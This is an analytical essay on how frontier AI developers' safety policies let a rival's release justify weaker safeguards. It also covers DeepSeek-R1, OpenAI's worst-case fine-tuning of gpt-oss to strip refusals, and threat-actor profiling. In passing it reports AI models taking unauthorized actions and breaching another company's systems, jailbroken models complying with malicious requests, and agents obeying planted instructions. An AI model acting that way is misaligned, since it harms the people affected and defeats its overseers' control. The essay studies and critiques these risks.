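Several developers' safety policies include some form of the parity argument. A company can consider a rival's model when deciding whether its own model is dangerous. Parity can then keep its model below the capability threshold, so the stronger safeguards are never required. Or the company can consider the rival's model later, when deciding how strong the safeguards must be. It then still has to call its own model dangerous and justify the weaker safeguards.

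Williams and colleagues collected the clauses that refer to rivals' models in the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, as they stood in October 2025. xAI had also published a safety framework by then, but they did not list it among those with such clauses.

### Thresholds that depend on other models

Meta's framework of February 2025 gives rivals' models the most weight. It sets thresholds by how far a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe the company has described in advance. A model reaches the critical threshold only if the catastrophe "would not occur without this particular model".

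Suppose two companies release equally capable models in the same month, and either model would let a small group build a weapon it could not build before. Neither model is essential, because the group could use the other one, so neither is critical under Meta's definition. Yet the releases have created a new danger. Williams and colleagues find it unclear how Meta applies the definition. They also note that Meta weighs benefits as well as risks when it releases models below the threshold, which may lead it to accept lighter safeguards. Competitors that compare themselves with Meta could then weaken their own.

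In a framework from the same month, Microsoft considers how much a model adds to the tools and information already available, including open-weight models, and which social and institutional factors affect whether a hazard leads to harm. Because the assessment combines several kinds of evidence, a rival model of equal capability need not decide the result.

For cyberattacks and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, Amazon asks whether a model gives attackers material help beyond "other publicly available research or existing tools, such as internet search". "Existing tools" could include rivals' models, in which case the baseline rises as those models improve, or it could mean only search engines and textbooks, which would keep the baseline close to a world without AI.

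OpenAI and Anthropic avoid this problem in some of their thresholds by fixing the date of the comparison, so a rival's new release cannot move a model back below them. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to explain how the company complies with Californian and EU law, sorts models into three tiers for most of the risks it covers. A model reaches the second tier for biological and chemical weapons if it gives novices meaningful help beyond the tools available in 2021. Anthropic's threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons assumes a world in which the best AI models are those of 2023.

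In the *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI commits not to deploy a model whose residual risk exceeds acceptable levels. The framework has no clause on rivals' safeguards, which OpenAI covers in an older, voluntary document.

### OpenAI's conditions for weaker safeguards

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, published in April 2025, covers biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. A model has High capability in one of these areas if it significantly increases the risk of severe harm by an existing route, and Critical capability if it creates a meaningful risk of severe harm by a new one.

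If another developer builds or releases a model with High or Critical capability and without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust the safeguards it requires in that area. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It must also judge that the adjustment "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm", acknowledge the adjustment publicly, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support that claim.

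These conditions are the most detailed in any of the six policies, but two of them are weaker than they look. OpenAI doesn't say how large an increase must be to count as meaningful. In the example of 100 criminal groups, dropping the closed model's safeguards raised the expected number of successful attacks from 0.80 to 1.00 a year. Someone could describe that as a 25% increase or as one extra successful attack every five years.

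The requirement to stay more protective than the rival sets almost no minimum for safeguards when the rival's model is open-weight. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards stop 90% of would-be attackers, while the rival's stop 5% because most attackers can remove them. OpenAI could let its figure fall to 10% and still meet this requirement, so only the judgement about overall risk would prevent the reduction.

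The clause also applies to all the safeguards in a capability area, including protections against a model that acts against its developer's wishes. A rival's carelessness doesn't justify weakening those protections, so a better clause would apply only to safeguards against misuse.

A rival's model can also influence OpenAI's decisions without any of these conditions. The company's Safety Advisory Group, a panel of staff appointed by its leadership, judges whether a new model's safeguards are sufficient. Among other things, it considers the baseline risk from other companies' models that have crossed the same thresholds, reviewing those models and any public evidence of their safeguards. After a rival's release, the group could therefore conclude that modest safeguards are enough. OpenAI would not have adjusted its requirements, so it would have nothing to acknowledge publicly.

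The conditions were easy to overlook when the framework came out. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of a sentence that leaves them out, in which OpenAI said that it "may adjust our requirements" if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

OpenAI is revising the framework. In 2025 it expected to revise it before any of its models reached Critical capability. On August 7, 2026, it determined that Astra, a model still in development, might have reached that level in cybersecurity. It announced the revision eleven days later in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). According to its *Path to Astra*, OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating under the existing framework on September 1 and required stronger safeguards for the release.

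Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the August announcement also came after another unreleased OpenAI model breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI stopped one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold. It also extended its monitoring, which takes roughly 20% as much computing power as the monitored models use. OpenAI did not mention rivals when explaining its decisions. It took these burdensome steps without waiting for its competitors, but the danger came mainly from its own models' behaviour during research, so the episode is weak evidence of how it would respond to a rival that made hacking tools freely available.

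### Protection against theft at Google DeepMind and in the EU code

Google DeepMind's first framework, from May 2024, did not mention competitors' safeguards. In February 2025 the company added that its adoption of the framework's protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. It removed that sentence in September 2025 but kept a narrower version of the idea. Williams and colleagues quote a passage that lets Google DeepMind adjust its recommended security levels if a model's capabilities are not meaningfully different from those of publicly available models with weaker security, or if the benefits of releasing the weights outweigh the risks.

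The parity argument is strong when applied to theft protection if the rival's weights are free to download. But "publicly available" could also describe a closed model that anyone can use through a website. In that case, stealing the weights of an equally capable model would give the thief something new, a copy without filters or monitoring. The clause would be safer if it referred only to open-weight models.

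The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can follow to show that they comply with the AI Act, covers safety measures in Commitment 5 and security measures in Commitment 6. According to Williams and colleagues, Commitment 6 appears to let a developer assess security risks relative to open models, but it is less clear whether a developer may assess safety risks relative to competitors. On this reading, the member of the risk team who wanted to lower the cyber rating could cite the code to support lighter protection against theft, but would have no clear support for removing the filters that stop criminals from using the model.

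The code also has a provision on models that are "similarly safe or safer", which OpenAI applies to the reports it has to keep on its models. Every six months, the company decides whether to update the reports on its most capable models. Under the *Frontier Governance Framework*, it will not consider an update necessary if the model's capabilities have not materially changed, if a more capable model is due within a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe or safer. Used this way, the provision reduces paperwork and does not permit weaker safeguards. As with the railway rule GAMAB, such a comparison protects the public only if the model used for comparison is itself safe.

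OpenAI also promises to update a report if it has reason to believe that something has materially undermined the grounds for accepting a model's risk. Its examples are further training, new uses of the model and serious incidents. A sharp rise in the number of attackers could undermine those grounds just as much, and a developer could easily add it to the list.

### Anthropic's changing exception

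Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. Under a very narrow exception for rivals' actions, Anthropic might loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if a clearly bad actor was scaling up AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, and if AI would help in the defence. It would do so only in consultation with governments.

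In October 2024 Anthropic replaced its 2023 exception, which had been based on the need for AI in an emergency defence, with a much broader one in a footnote. The new exception applied if another developer had passed one of Anthropic's capability thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards and in a way that posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic reasoned that the marginal risk it added would then be small, so it might lower the safeguards it required of itself. In return, it promised to acknowledge the overall level of risk and to lobby the US government for regulation, instead of consulting the government as the 2023 exception had provided. The footnote was still in the policy in May 2025.

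Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, a complete rewrite, took effect in February 2026, and version 3.4 followed in July. Anthropic no longer needs an exception because it has limited what it promises unconditionally. The policy now separates the company's own plans, which it expects to achieve whatever others do, from recommendations for the whole industry, which it does not commit to following alone.

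| Capability | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Helping people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons | Maintain or improve its current filters, access controls and security | A strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
| Replacing the rare experts needed to develop new weapons of this kind | Extend protections of at least the same strength to more uses, and advise governments on early detection | The same argument for well-funded teams, probably with much tighter security |
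| Sabotage by AI systems with wide access to sensitive assets | Report on the systems' abilities, their behaviour and the monitoring | A strong argument that the systems will not commit sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely |
| Automating the work of top research teams | Ambitious security research, full records of AI development, and better tests of alignment and safeguards | A strong argument that covers users backed by leading states, and insiders up to the chief executive |

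Anthropic expects, but does not guarantee, that it will itself meet the industry recommendation for known weapons and sabotage. For automated research, where the possible harm is greatest, it expects only to lead the industry in reducing risk and says it cannot make guarantees alone. The table has no separate row for cyberattacks, although the evidence of how far open-weight models lag is strongest for that danger.

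### Whether the rewrite weakened a real commitment

Anthropic has given up less than its description of its earlier policy suggests. It describes that policy as a commitment to keep the absolute risk from its own models acceptably low, whatever its competitors did. But the 2024 footnote had already allowed it to lower its safeguards because of another developer, and Anthropic could revise the policy whenever it wanted, as it still can.

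Williams and Freund, of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) in London, fear that other companies will use Anthropic's reasoning as an excuse. They also note that policies of this kind were a foundation for AI laws in California, New York and the EU, so a weaker voluntary policy could affect what lawmakers later consider reasonable.

On balance, the rewrite weakened the commitment. Under the footnote, Anthropic could lower its safeguards only if another developer had passed a threshold or was about to. Now it can fall short of its own recommendations even when neither is true. But outsiders should learn much more about how it reaches its decisions.

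### What Anthropic must disclose and who must approve

Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, in which it must assess the absolute risk that remains after safeguards for each kind of threat. It also promises to acknowledge when its models pose significant absolute risks, even if they add little to the risk from other developers' models. A Risk Report should therefore never give a marginal figure without the absolute one. In the 100-group example, Anthropic would have to state both that attackers succeed 0.80 times a year in total and that its safeguards prevent only 0.20 successes.

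Further duties apply if Anthropic finds that AI systems like its own pose a high absolute risk across the industry and it justifies going ahead partly by its small marginal contribution. The report must then add four analyses:

- what the company knows about how its models' abilities and safeguards compare with those of competitors
- how this comparison affected its risk assessment
- the benefits, if any, of keeping its existing models or developing more capable ones
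- what it has done to make the public aware of the risks and to encourage regulation

The second analysis is the most useful to outside readers because it shows how much the decision depends on assumptions about rivals. The fourth retains the 2024 promise to seek regulation, but a company can meet it with a few speeches and meetings.

Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, normally approve a Risk Report and then inform the Board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that elects some of the company's directors. If the marginal argument plays a major role in the decision to go ahead, the Board and the Trust must both explicitly approve the report.

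This extra approval is a real check, but Anthropic needs it only when the marginal risk argument plays a "major role". The four analyses are required when the company relies "partly" on that argument. Anthropic does not define the difference, and the Responsible Scaling Officer makes the judgement calls on how to interpret the policy, so the officer may decide whether their own approval is enough.

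Relying on marginal risk also does not by itself require Anthropic to commission an outside review. It must do so only if a report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated AI research and the public version leaves out information that an outside researcher would need. The Trust can ask for a review in other cases and must approve the reviewers, who must not have a financial interest in the company. The Trust would have good reason to ask when a decision depends on a rival's weakness, since the company has an interest in finding its competitors worse than they are.

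### The three scenarios in Appendix A

Anthropic has also made some promises that depend on competitors. Two of them concern "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines as those that could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or that have probably helped to double the pace of AI progress. In July 2026 Anthropic clarified that a model does not qualify if it speeds up research while other factors slow overall progress by as much.

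Appendix A of the policy sets out three scenarios:

- **Anthropic in the lead.** Anthropic has a highly capable model, or is about to have one, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon follow. It will then require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and will delay development and deployment as long as necessary, unless it loses its lead.
- **Competitors with strong safety measures.** There is strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or soon will, can make a strong argument of this kind. Anthropic will then match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, and will delay until it can.
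- **A better safeguard elsewhere.** There is strong evidence that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at a similar or lower cost. It will then make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay anything.

Unlike OpenAI's clause, these scenarios all concern when Anthropic must do more, and none allows it to lower a safeguard. But they leave out the situation that the parity argument is about. Suppose Anthropic has a highly capable model and two competitors will have one within three months, but only one of them can show that its model is safe. Anthropic is not far enough ahead for the first scenario, and the other competitor's failure to show safety rules out the second, so neither promise to delay applies.

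An open-weight developer could fill that role if it was close to automating AI research. No one has published a measurement of how far open-weight models lag in that ability, so people outside the companies can't tell how likely this is.

Poor evidence about competitors also has opposite effects at the two companies. OpenAI must confirm that a rival's safeguards are weak before it lowers its own, so its safeguards should stay in place if the evidence is poor. Anthropic has to delay only if there is clear or strong evidence about its competitors, so poor evidence leaves it free to continue. Anthropic says it may pause in other circumstances too, and would strongly consider doing so, but does not commit to it.

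### Who decides, on what evidence and for how long

| | OpenAI, April 2025 | Anthropic, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of a careless rival | OpenAI may lower its required safeguards in the same area | Anthropic may cite its small marginal contribution as a reason to go ahead |
| Who decides | The chief executive or a delegate, advised by the Safety Advisory Group; the board can reverse the decision | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer; also the Board and the Trust if the argument plays a major role |
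| Evidence | Rigorous confirmation of the rival's capability and weaker safeguards, and a judgement about overall risk | An account of what the company knows about competitors and how it used this |
| Publicity | A public acknowledgement, with information about the comparison | Four analyses in a published report, which the company may redact |
| End date | None, but the company reviews the framework at least once a year | None, but a new report follows within six months |

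OpenAI requires stronger evidence than Anthropic before making an adjustment because of a rival, but its approval rules are less strict. Its leadership can act without the Safety Advisory Group, and such an adjustment needs no approval beyond the usual one. Anthropic requires two bodies outside its management to agree, but does not say how good the information about competitors must be. A stronger policy would require confirmation, as OpenAI does, and approval from outside management, as Anthropic does, and would have someone outside the company test the rival's model.

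Neither company sets an end date for a decision based on a rival's weakness. Anthropic comes closer because it has to repeat its analysis in each Risk Report for as long as it relies on the argument. OpenAI's clause could leave lower safeguards in place after the rival had improved. If an adjustment expired after six months, the company would have to show that attackers were still using the other model before renewing it. An expiry date would matter most for closed rivals, since copies of an open-weight model stay in circulation.

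Neither company's documents record a decision to weaken safeguards on these grounds. Anthropic's change log, which runs to July 2026, lists no such step, and OpenAI's announcements about Astra in August and September describe only stronger protections. OpenAI would have to acknowledge a formal adjustment publicly, so outsiders should hear of one. A similar decision at Meta, Microsoft or Amazon would be harder to notice, because a company that compares its model with rivals' when rating it may conclude that the model is below the threshold and so have no reduction in safeguards to announce.

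## DeepSeek-R1 and the decisions that followed

On January 20, 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek published R1, an open-weight model that roughly matched one of OpenAI's best models. Within three months, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had both added clauses about rivals to their safety frameworks. Apart from the timing, there is little evidence that R1 caused these changes. There is much better evidence that Chinese open-weight models influenced OpenAI's decision to release its own open-weight models in August 2025.

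### What DeepSeek released

R1 is a reasoning model, which works through a problem in steps before it answers. DeepSeek published it under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change and sell it with almost no conditions. DeepSeek also published six smaller models it had trained on R1's answers. The smallest has 1.5 billion weights, compared with R1's 671 billion, and can run on an ordinary laptop.

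DeepSeek (2025) claimed in its release note that R1 performed on a par with OpenAI's o1. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang et al., 2025) gives the scores behind the claim, comparing R1 with the December 2024 version of o1.

| Test | R1 | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 79.8% | 79.2% |
| Codeforces (competitive programming, rating) | 2,029 | 2,061 |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing real software) | 49.2% | 48.9% |
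| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 71.5% | 75.7% |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 30.1% | 47.0% |

DeepSeek took o1's scores from official reports because it had difficulty using the model from mainland China, so the two models were not tested under identical conditions. The larger limitation for a risk rating is that none of these tests measures hacking or help with weapons; R1 had reached parity in mathematics and programming.

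R1 was also cheap. According to VentureBeat, OpenAI charged $15 per million input tokens and $60 per million output tokens for o1, while DeepSeek charged $0.55 and $2.19 for R1, about 27 times less. Guo and colleagues put the cost of turning DeepSeek's existing V3 model into R1 at $294,000. They also published the method, so other developers could copy it, which made further models of this kind likely.

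On January 27 the chipmaker Nvidia lost 17% of its market value, or close to $600 billion. NBC DFW's *Nvidia sheds almost $600 billion in market cap* calls this the biggest drop ever for a US company. Investors were worried about competition, so the fall is evidence of how much pressure R1 put on American companies but not of how dangerous the model was.

In its own tests, DeepSeek rated R1's safety as moderate, similar to that of the May 2024 version of GPT-4o. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that users can trick the model into giving plans for making explosives, and that its better reasoning makes such plans more workable. They rate its safety much higher when it runs with DeepSeek's separate risk control system, but anyone who downloads the weights can leave that system out.

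In September 2025, the US government published its own assessment, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, which covers R1, its May update, R1-0528, and the later V3.1. When testers used a common trick for getting around refusals, R1-0528 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, while the American models complied with 8%. Software agents built on R1-0528 were 12 times as likely as those built on the American models to obey malicious instructions planted by an outsider, which mainly endangers the agents' users. In software engineering and hacking, the best American model solved over 20% more tasks than the best DeepSeek model.

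This evaluation does not show how R1 compared with its rivals in January 2025, because the American models included GPT-5, which OpenAI released seven months after R1. The evaluation also had a political purpose, and the US commerce secretary presented it as proof that "American AI dominates". The figures on refusals matter most for casual users, since a skilled group can remove the refusals. By the time of the evaluation, many more people were using such models, and downloads of DeepSeek's models had risen by nearly 1,000% since January.

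### Whether R1 changed the safety policies

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 2024 | At a summit in Seoul, AI companies promise to publish safety frameworks |
| October 2024 | Anthropic adds its exception for rivals without equivalent safeguards |
| January 20, 2025 | DeepSeek publishes R1 |
| January 31, 2025 | OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, calls for a different approach to open models |
| February 2025 | Google DeepMind makes its protocols partly dependent on what others do; Meta and Microsoft publish frameworks that take other models into account |
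| April 15, 2025 | OpenAI publishes its conditions for adjusting safeguards after a rival's release |
| August 5, 2025 | OpenAI releases its open-weight gpt-oss models |
| September 2025 | Google DeepMind drops its February sentence but keeps a narrower passage about publicly available models |

The Seoul summit is a simpler explanation for the February frameworks than R1. Companies had promised there to publish them in time for the next summit, which took place in Paris that month. Meta's *Our Approach to Frontier AI* presents its framework as fulfilling that promise, and Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, also traces the spread of such policies to Seoul. The frameworks would probably have come out in February without R1, although R1 could still have led a company to add a sentence about rivals at the last minute.

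Anthropic's exception is the best evidence that developers did not need R1 to think of the parity argument. It appeared three months before R1 and rested on much the same reasoning as OpenAI's clause.

The companies' announcements don't mention DeepSeek. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) introduces the clause under the heading "Responding to shifts in the frontier landscape" and names no rival. Meta wrote of a "fiercely competitive global landscape" and called open release essential to American leadership, but it was publishing the weights of its Llama models long before R1.

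R1 would not have met the condition in OpenAI's clause either, because the clause applies only to rival models with High or Critical capability. OpenAI rated its o3 model below High in biology and hacking, and R1-0528 generally did worse than o3 in OpenAI's later biology tests. OpenAI may still have had R1's successors in mind when it wrote the clause.

Critics of the April update attributed it to competition. Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of OpenAI, said that competitive pressure, not safety, governed the company's decisions (Goldman and Kahn, 2025, *OpenAI updated its safety framework*). He may have been right about the pressure, but he was judging from outside, and it could have come from OpenAI's strong American competitors as well as DeepSeek.

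Drafts of the frameworks could settle whether R1 influenced the clauses if those from before January 20 lacked them and later ones had them, especially alongside messages explaining the change. An account by someone who took part in the drafting could also settle it. None of this evidence seems to be public. Comparing companies does not help much, because only six had such clauses in October 2025 and several had been working to the same deadline. R1 may have influenced the wording at Google DeepMind and OpenAI, but nobody has shown that it did.

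There is better evidence that R1 affected OpenAI's policy on openness. Eleven days after the release, a Reddit user asked Altman whether OpenAI would consider publishing some model weights. He answered that the company was discussing it and that he personally thought it had been "on the wrong side of history". He added that not everyone at OpenAI shared this view and that the matter was not the company's highest priority (full reply reproduced in Willison, 2025).

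Fortune (2025) reported in April that DeepSeek appeared to be the direct cause of OpenAI's turn to open models, but that industry insiders pointed to broader reasons. Business customers wanted models they could inspect and adapt, and OpenAI's shrinking lead made it harder to justify keeping everything closed. Altman had acknowledged in January that DeepSeek had reduced that lead. R1 therefore probably sped up a change that OpenAI had other reasons to make.

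### How OpenAI decided to release gpt-oss

OpenAI released two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b, in August 2025. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company investigated before the release whether attackers could retrain the larger model to reach High capability in biology or hacking. It also investigated whether the release would significantly advance the biological abilities of open models in general, which is a question about parity.

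Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe the tests in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. They assumed an attacker who had technical skill, good training software and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but could not build such a model from scratch. They then used OpenAI's own training methods to do what this attacker might do.

They first rewarded the model for answering harmful requests. Refusals fell to almost zero, and the model kept its general abilities. To improve its biology skills, they trained it to search the web and to practise on specialist questions, including laboratory procedures in which o3 had planted errors for it to find. For hacking, they trained it on 264 puzzles from security competitions, in which players break into a prepared system to find hidden text.

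| Test of the retrained gpt-oss-120b | Compared with o3 | Compared with existing open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Hands-on biological knowledge | One point better | About level with Kimi K2 |
| Errors in published laboratory procedures | Worse | Slightly better than R1-0528 |
| Long questions about biological threats | Worse | No clear difference from R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking |
| Errors in unpublished laboratory procedures | Worse | Significantly better than all three |
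| Four outside biology tests, on average | About level | 3 to 5 points better than R1-0528 |
| Professional-level hacking puzzles | Slightly worse | Not compared |

Retraining barely improved the model's hacking. The original had never refused in these tests, and its failures mostly came from general weaknesses such as poor time management. Neither gpt-oss nor o3 completed any of five simulated network attacks without hints. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional puzzle to solve 75% of them. An attacker could make that many attempts when searching published code for flaws, but doing so on a live network would risk discovery.

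OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that even the retrained model did not reach High capability, so the company did not need its April clause. OpenAI then used the comparison with rivals as a further argument for release. Checking the model against a fixed threshold first is sounder than relying on parity alone. If the model had been above the threshold, parity would have been the main argument left, because OpenAI could not have kept effective safeguards on published weights.

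The comparison nevertheless shows how a rival's release can change a developer's assessment of its own model. OpenAI at first compared gpt-oss mainly with R1-0528. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tested both, found the retrained gpt-oss generally better. OpenAI then added Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2, which came out during the work. It concluded that gpt-oss did not significantly advance the abilities of open models, because these two had caught up. If OpenAI had finished before they came out, gpt-oss would have appeared to add more risk.

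No single rival matched gpt-oss on every test. Kimi K2 was about level on hands-on knowledge and R1-0528 was close on published procedures, but none of the three rivals was close on unpublished procedures. OpenAI based its answer on the fact that, on most tests, at least one existing open model came close. An attacker would have needed several models to get what gpt-oss offered in one. Wallace and colleagues accept that the release may have added a small amount of biological risk.

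The study exaggerated the danger of gpt-oss relative to its rivals in one way, because OpenAI retrained only its own model and the rivals might also have improved with such training. It understated that danger in another way by comparing the models only on test scores, although Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that some models are easier to run or retrain. The larger gpt-oss model fits on a single high-end chip with 80 gigabytes of memory, while R1 has almost six times as many weights. More people could therefore run gpt-oss, and comparing scores does not account for the harm they might do.

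OpenAI had also tried to limit gpt-oss's biological knowledge by filtering hazardous material out of the training data and roughly halving several biology datasets. But gpt-oss did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose training data OpenAI had not reduced in this way. Filtering may be a durable defence when it works, but a developer has to check that the model lacks the knowledge.

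Wallace and colleagues write that they gave more weight to marginal risk than in earlier OpenAI releases because the company could do little once the weights were out. One could instead argue that a developer that cannot correct a mistake has more reason to care about total risk, and that the rivals it compares itself with cannot withdraw their models either. Wallace and colleagues partly accept this, since they warn that many small steps could add up to High or Critical capability.

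OpenAI submitted its method for testing the model to three outside reviewers, including METR and SecureBio. They made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including nine of the 12 that the reviewers considered most urgent. The decision to release the model remained with OpenAI.

### Models that OpenAI and Anthropic held back in 2026

Open-weight models became much better at hacking during 2026, but OpenAI and Anthropic repeatedly delayed or restricted their most capable models. These decisions are only weak evidence against the parity argument, because those models were ahead of any open-weight model at the time. A more direct test would be whether Anthropic relaxed the filters on Claude Opus 4.6 after GLM-5.2 caught up with it on short hacking tasks in June. Anthropic's policies record no such change, but they might not mention a small one.

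Anthropic limited access to its Mythos-class models until June 2026. According to Zhang, it kept Mythos from the public because of cybersecurity concerns. Given the usual lag between closed and open-weight models, such a restriction can give defenders a few months to repair flaws before attackers have a similar tool. The safeguards therefore help most until open-weight models reach parity.

OpenAI based its August decision about Astra on its own tests. It announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had Critical capability in hacking. A model reaches that level if, for example, it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and turn them into working attacks without human help. OpenAI had not established that Astra could do this, but it paused internal work with the model wherever that work did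 not meet stricter security requirements. It also promised to have government agencies and outside safety organisations test the model. OpenAI said it wanted defenders to find and fix flaws before attackers could use them, and it did not cite rivals as a reason for its decision.

Other pauses that summer followed incidents with the companies' own models. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and that each team had to meet set criteria before returning to its previous work. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI introduced monitoring that alerts staff within 30 minutes of worrying behaviour and pauses the model if they cannot resolve the alert in that time. These measures guard against loss of control, so a rival reaching parity would not justify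 skipping them.

Anthropic went further on November 30. It paused the general release of new frontier models until it had improved its misuse classifiers, which detect harmful requests, and this delayed some launches. It also put off training its next generation of models by at least six weeks, from November to January. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that the company will use the time to better protect the new model's weights and improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it acts as people intend. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that no incident had prompted the delay and that it could last longer. The models customers already use are unaffected.

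The company is also moving more than 100 technical staff to safety and security work. It will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research aimed at improving later ones. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Amodei wants a legal waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days for the whole industry.

These steps are hard to reconcile with the fear of falling behind by acting alone, which Williams and Freund describe as Anthropic's main justification for its February policy change. According to Quartz (2026), Anthropic argued in June that a pause by one company would change who leads the field without bringing about the wider deliberation needed. A six-week delay is much less than a full pause, but Amodei called it "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

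The explanation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) is that a leading company can raise standards at other companies. Amodei asks recruits who choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down, and says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. Amodei has a stake in this strategy. The essay still rejects stopping AI development altogether, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

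Anthropic also had reasons to want to appear careful. Nolan notes that the company had just listed its shares, more than 100 protesters had gathered outside its headquarters on the day of the listing, and a coalition of critics had declared it unsafe days earlier. Its shares rose by roughly 7% when the market opened after the announcement. One morning's trading is weak evidence, but it gives no sign that investors expected Anthropic to lose its position because of the delay.

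## What threat actor activity says about risk

OpenAI and Anthropic held back models in 2026 partly because of what attackers might do with them. Evidence of what attackers actually do is harder to interpret than a test score. It concerns their intent to cause serious harm, their skill, and their opportunity, such as access to a capable model and a poorly defended target. Someone who lacks any one of these is unlikely to do much damage.

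A capable model can make up for missing skill, and an open release lets anyone use it, but neither does much to make people want to attack a hospital. A developer therefore has to ask what kind of activity has increased, because a hundred newcomers asking a chatbot how ransomware works may add less risk than one experienced gang with a better tool.

### Four signals

| Signal | Where it comes from | Main weakness |
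|---|---|---|
| Interest | Criminal forums, recruitment, published attack code | Talk is cheap, and much of it leads nowhere |
| Attempts on the developer's own models | The developer's monitoring and closed accounts | Covers only the attempts that the developer notices |
| Use of other models | Traces that investigators find after an attack, rivals' reports | Models on private machines leave few traces |
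| Harm achieved | Confirmed break-ins, losses, injuries | Arrives late, and often without evidence of whether AI helped |

Threat actors' interest is the earliest signal of risk and the least reliable. The security firm VulnCheck reviews code that people publish for exploiting software flaws. Peterson (2026), in *Death By 20,000 PoCs*, reports that VulnCheck's researchers had reviewed more than 17,800 samples and write-ups by mid-August, putting them on course to pass the total for 2025. But AI-written fakes had become common for well-known flaws, and the researchers most often rejected a sample because it contained no attack code. A developer that used the volume of such code to measure interest would partly be measuring how easily AI produces text.

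Harm is the most convincing signal, but it can take months to appear. Zhang cites figures from the security company Mandiant for break-ins in 2025. The median attacker had been inside the victim's network for 14 days before anyone noticed, and about 12% had been there for more than six months.

### A taxonomy of threat actors

Zhang's taxonomy is mainly for developers of open-weight models, who have to anticipate attackers before release. It describes a threat actor by six attributes, each with five tiers except operational infrastructure, which has four.

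| Attribute | Lowest tier | Highest tier |
|---|---|---|
| Technical sophistication | Types requests into existing AI services | Achieves things with AI that experts thought impossible |
| Prior domain knowledge | Knows nothing relevant | Has mastered the field and can innovate |
| Organisational capacity | One person or a very small cluster | Institution of 100 or more people |
| Operational infrastructure | Publicly available resources | Large facilities of its own |
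| Financial capacity | Under $1,000 | Over $10 million |
| Time horizon | Under a day | Over six months |

Zhang based the financial tiers on real cases. Nearly all of 40 terrorist plots in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013 cost less than $50,000. In 2026 prices, the September 11 attacks cost about $900,000, and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo spent about $69 million on its nerve gas programme.

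One of the two worked profiles is a radicalised graduate researcher who works alone, has access to a university laboratory and less than $1,000, and plans for months. The other is a criminal group of five that has more money and technical skill, but knows little about its targets and plans over days. The two require different tests, although both could be described as "moderately capable". For the researcher, Zhang suggests testing whether the model helps people with expertise to plan. For the group, the tests should measure whether the model fills gaps in knowledge and speeds up research on targets.

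The taxonomy covers capacity but not intent, and Zhang leaves acceptable levels of risk to later work, so it does not produce a rating by itself. A developer could still use it as the first step towards one. The developer would choose the profiles that matter, test the model with the time, money and skill that each profile allows, and use threat actor activity to estimate how many groups fit each profile and how often they try to cause harm.

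In an invented example, 300 small criminal groups each make two attempts a year, succeed 1% of the time and cause $1 million of damage per success. Three expert groups each make one attempt a year, succeed 20% of the time and cause $50 million of damage per success. The small groups account for $6 million of expected harm a year and the expert groups for $30 million. Evidence of three more expert groups would raise the total from $36 million to $66 million, while evidence of 300 more small groups would raise it only to $42 million. Counting threat actors would give almost all the weight to the small groups.

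Assigning the tiers takes judgement, which goes wrong even in Zhang's own examples. The researcher has little experience of AI beyond consumer services, which fits the lowest tier of technical sophistication, but the profile puts them in the second, which is for people who run models themselves. The criminal group rents its infrastructure, but its tier is for actors who own theirs. Two assessors could easily put the same group in different tiers, so a developer should check whether a one-tier change would alter the rating.

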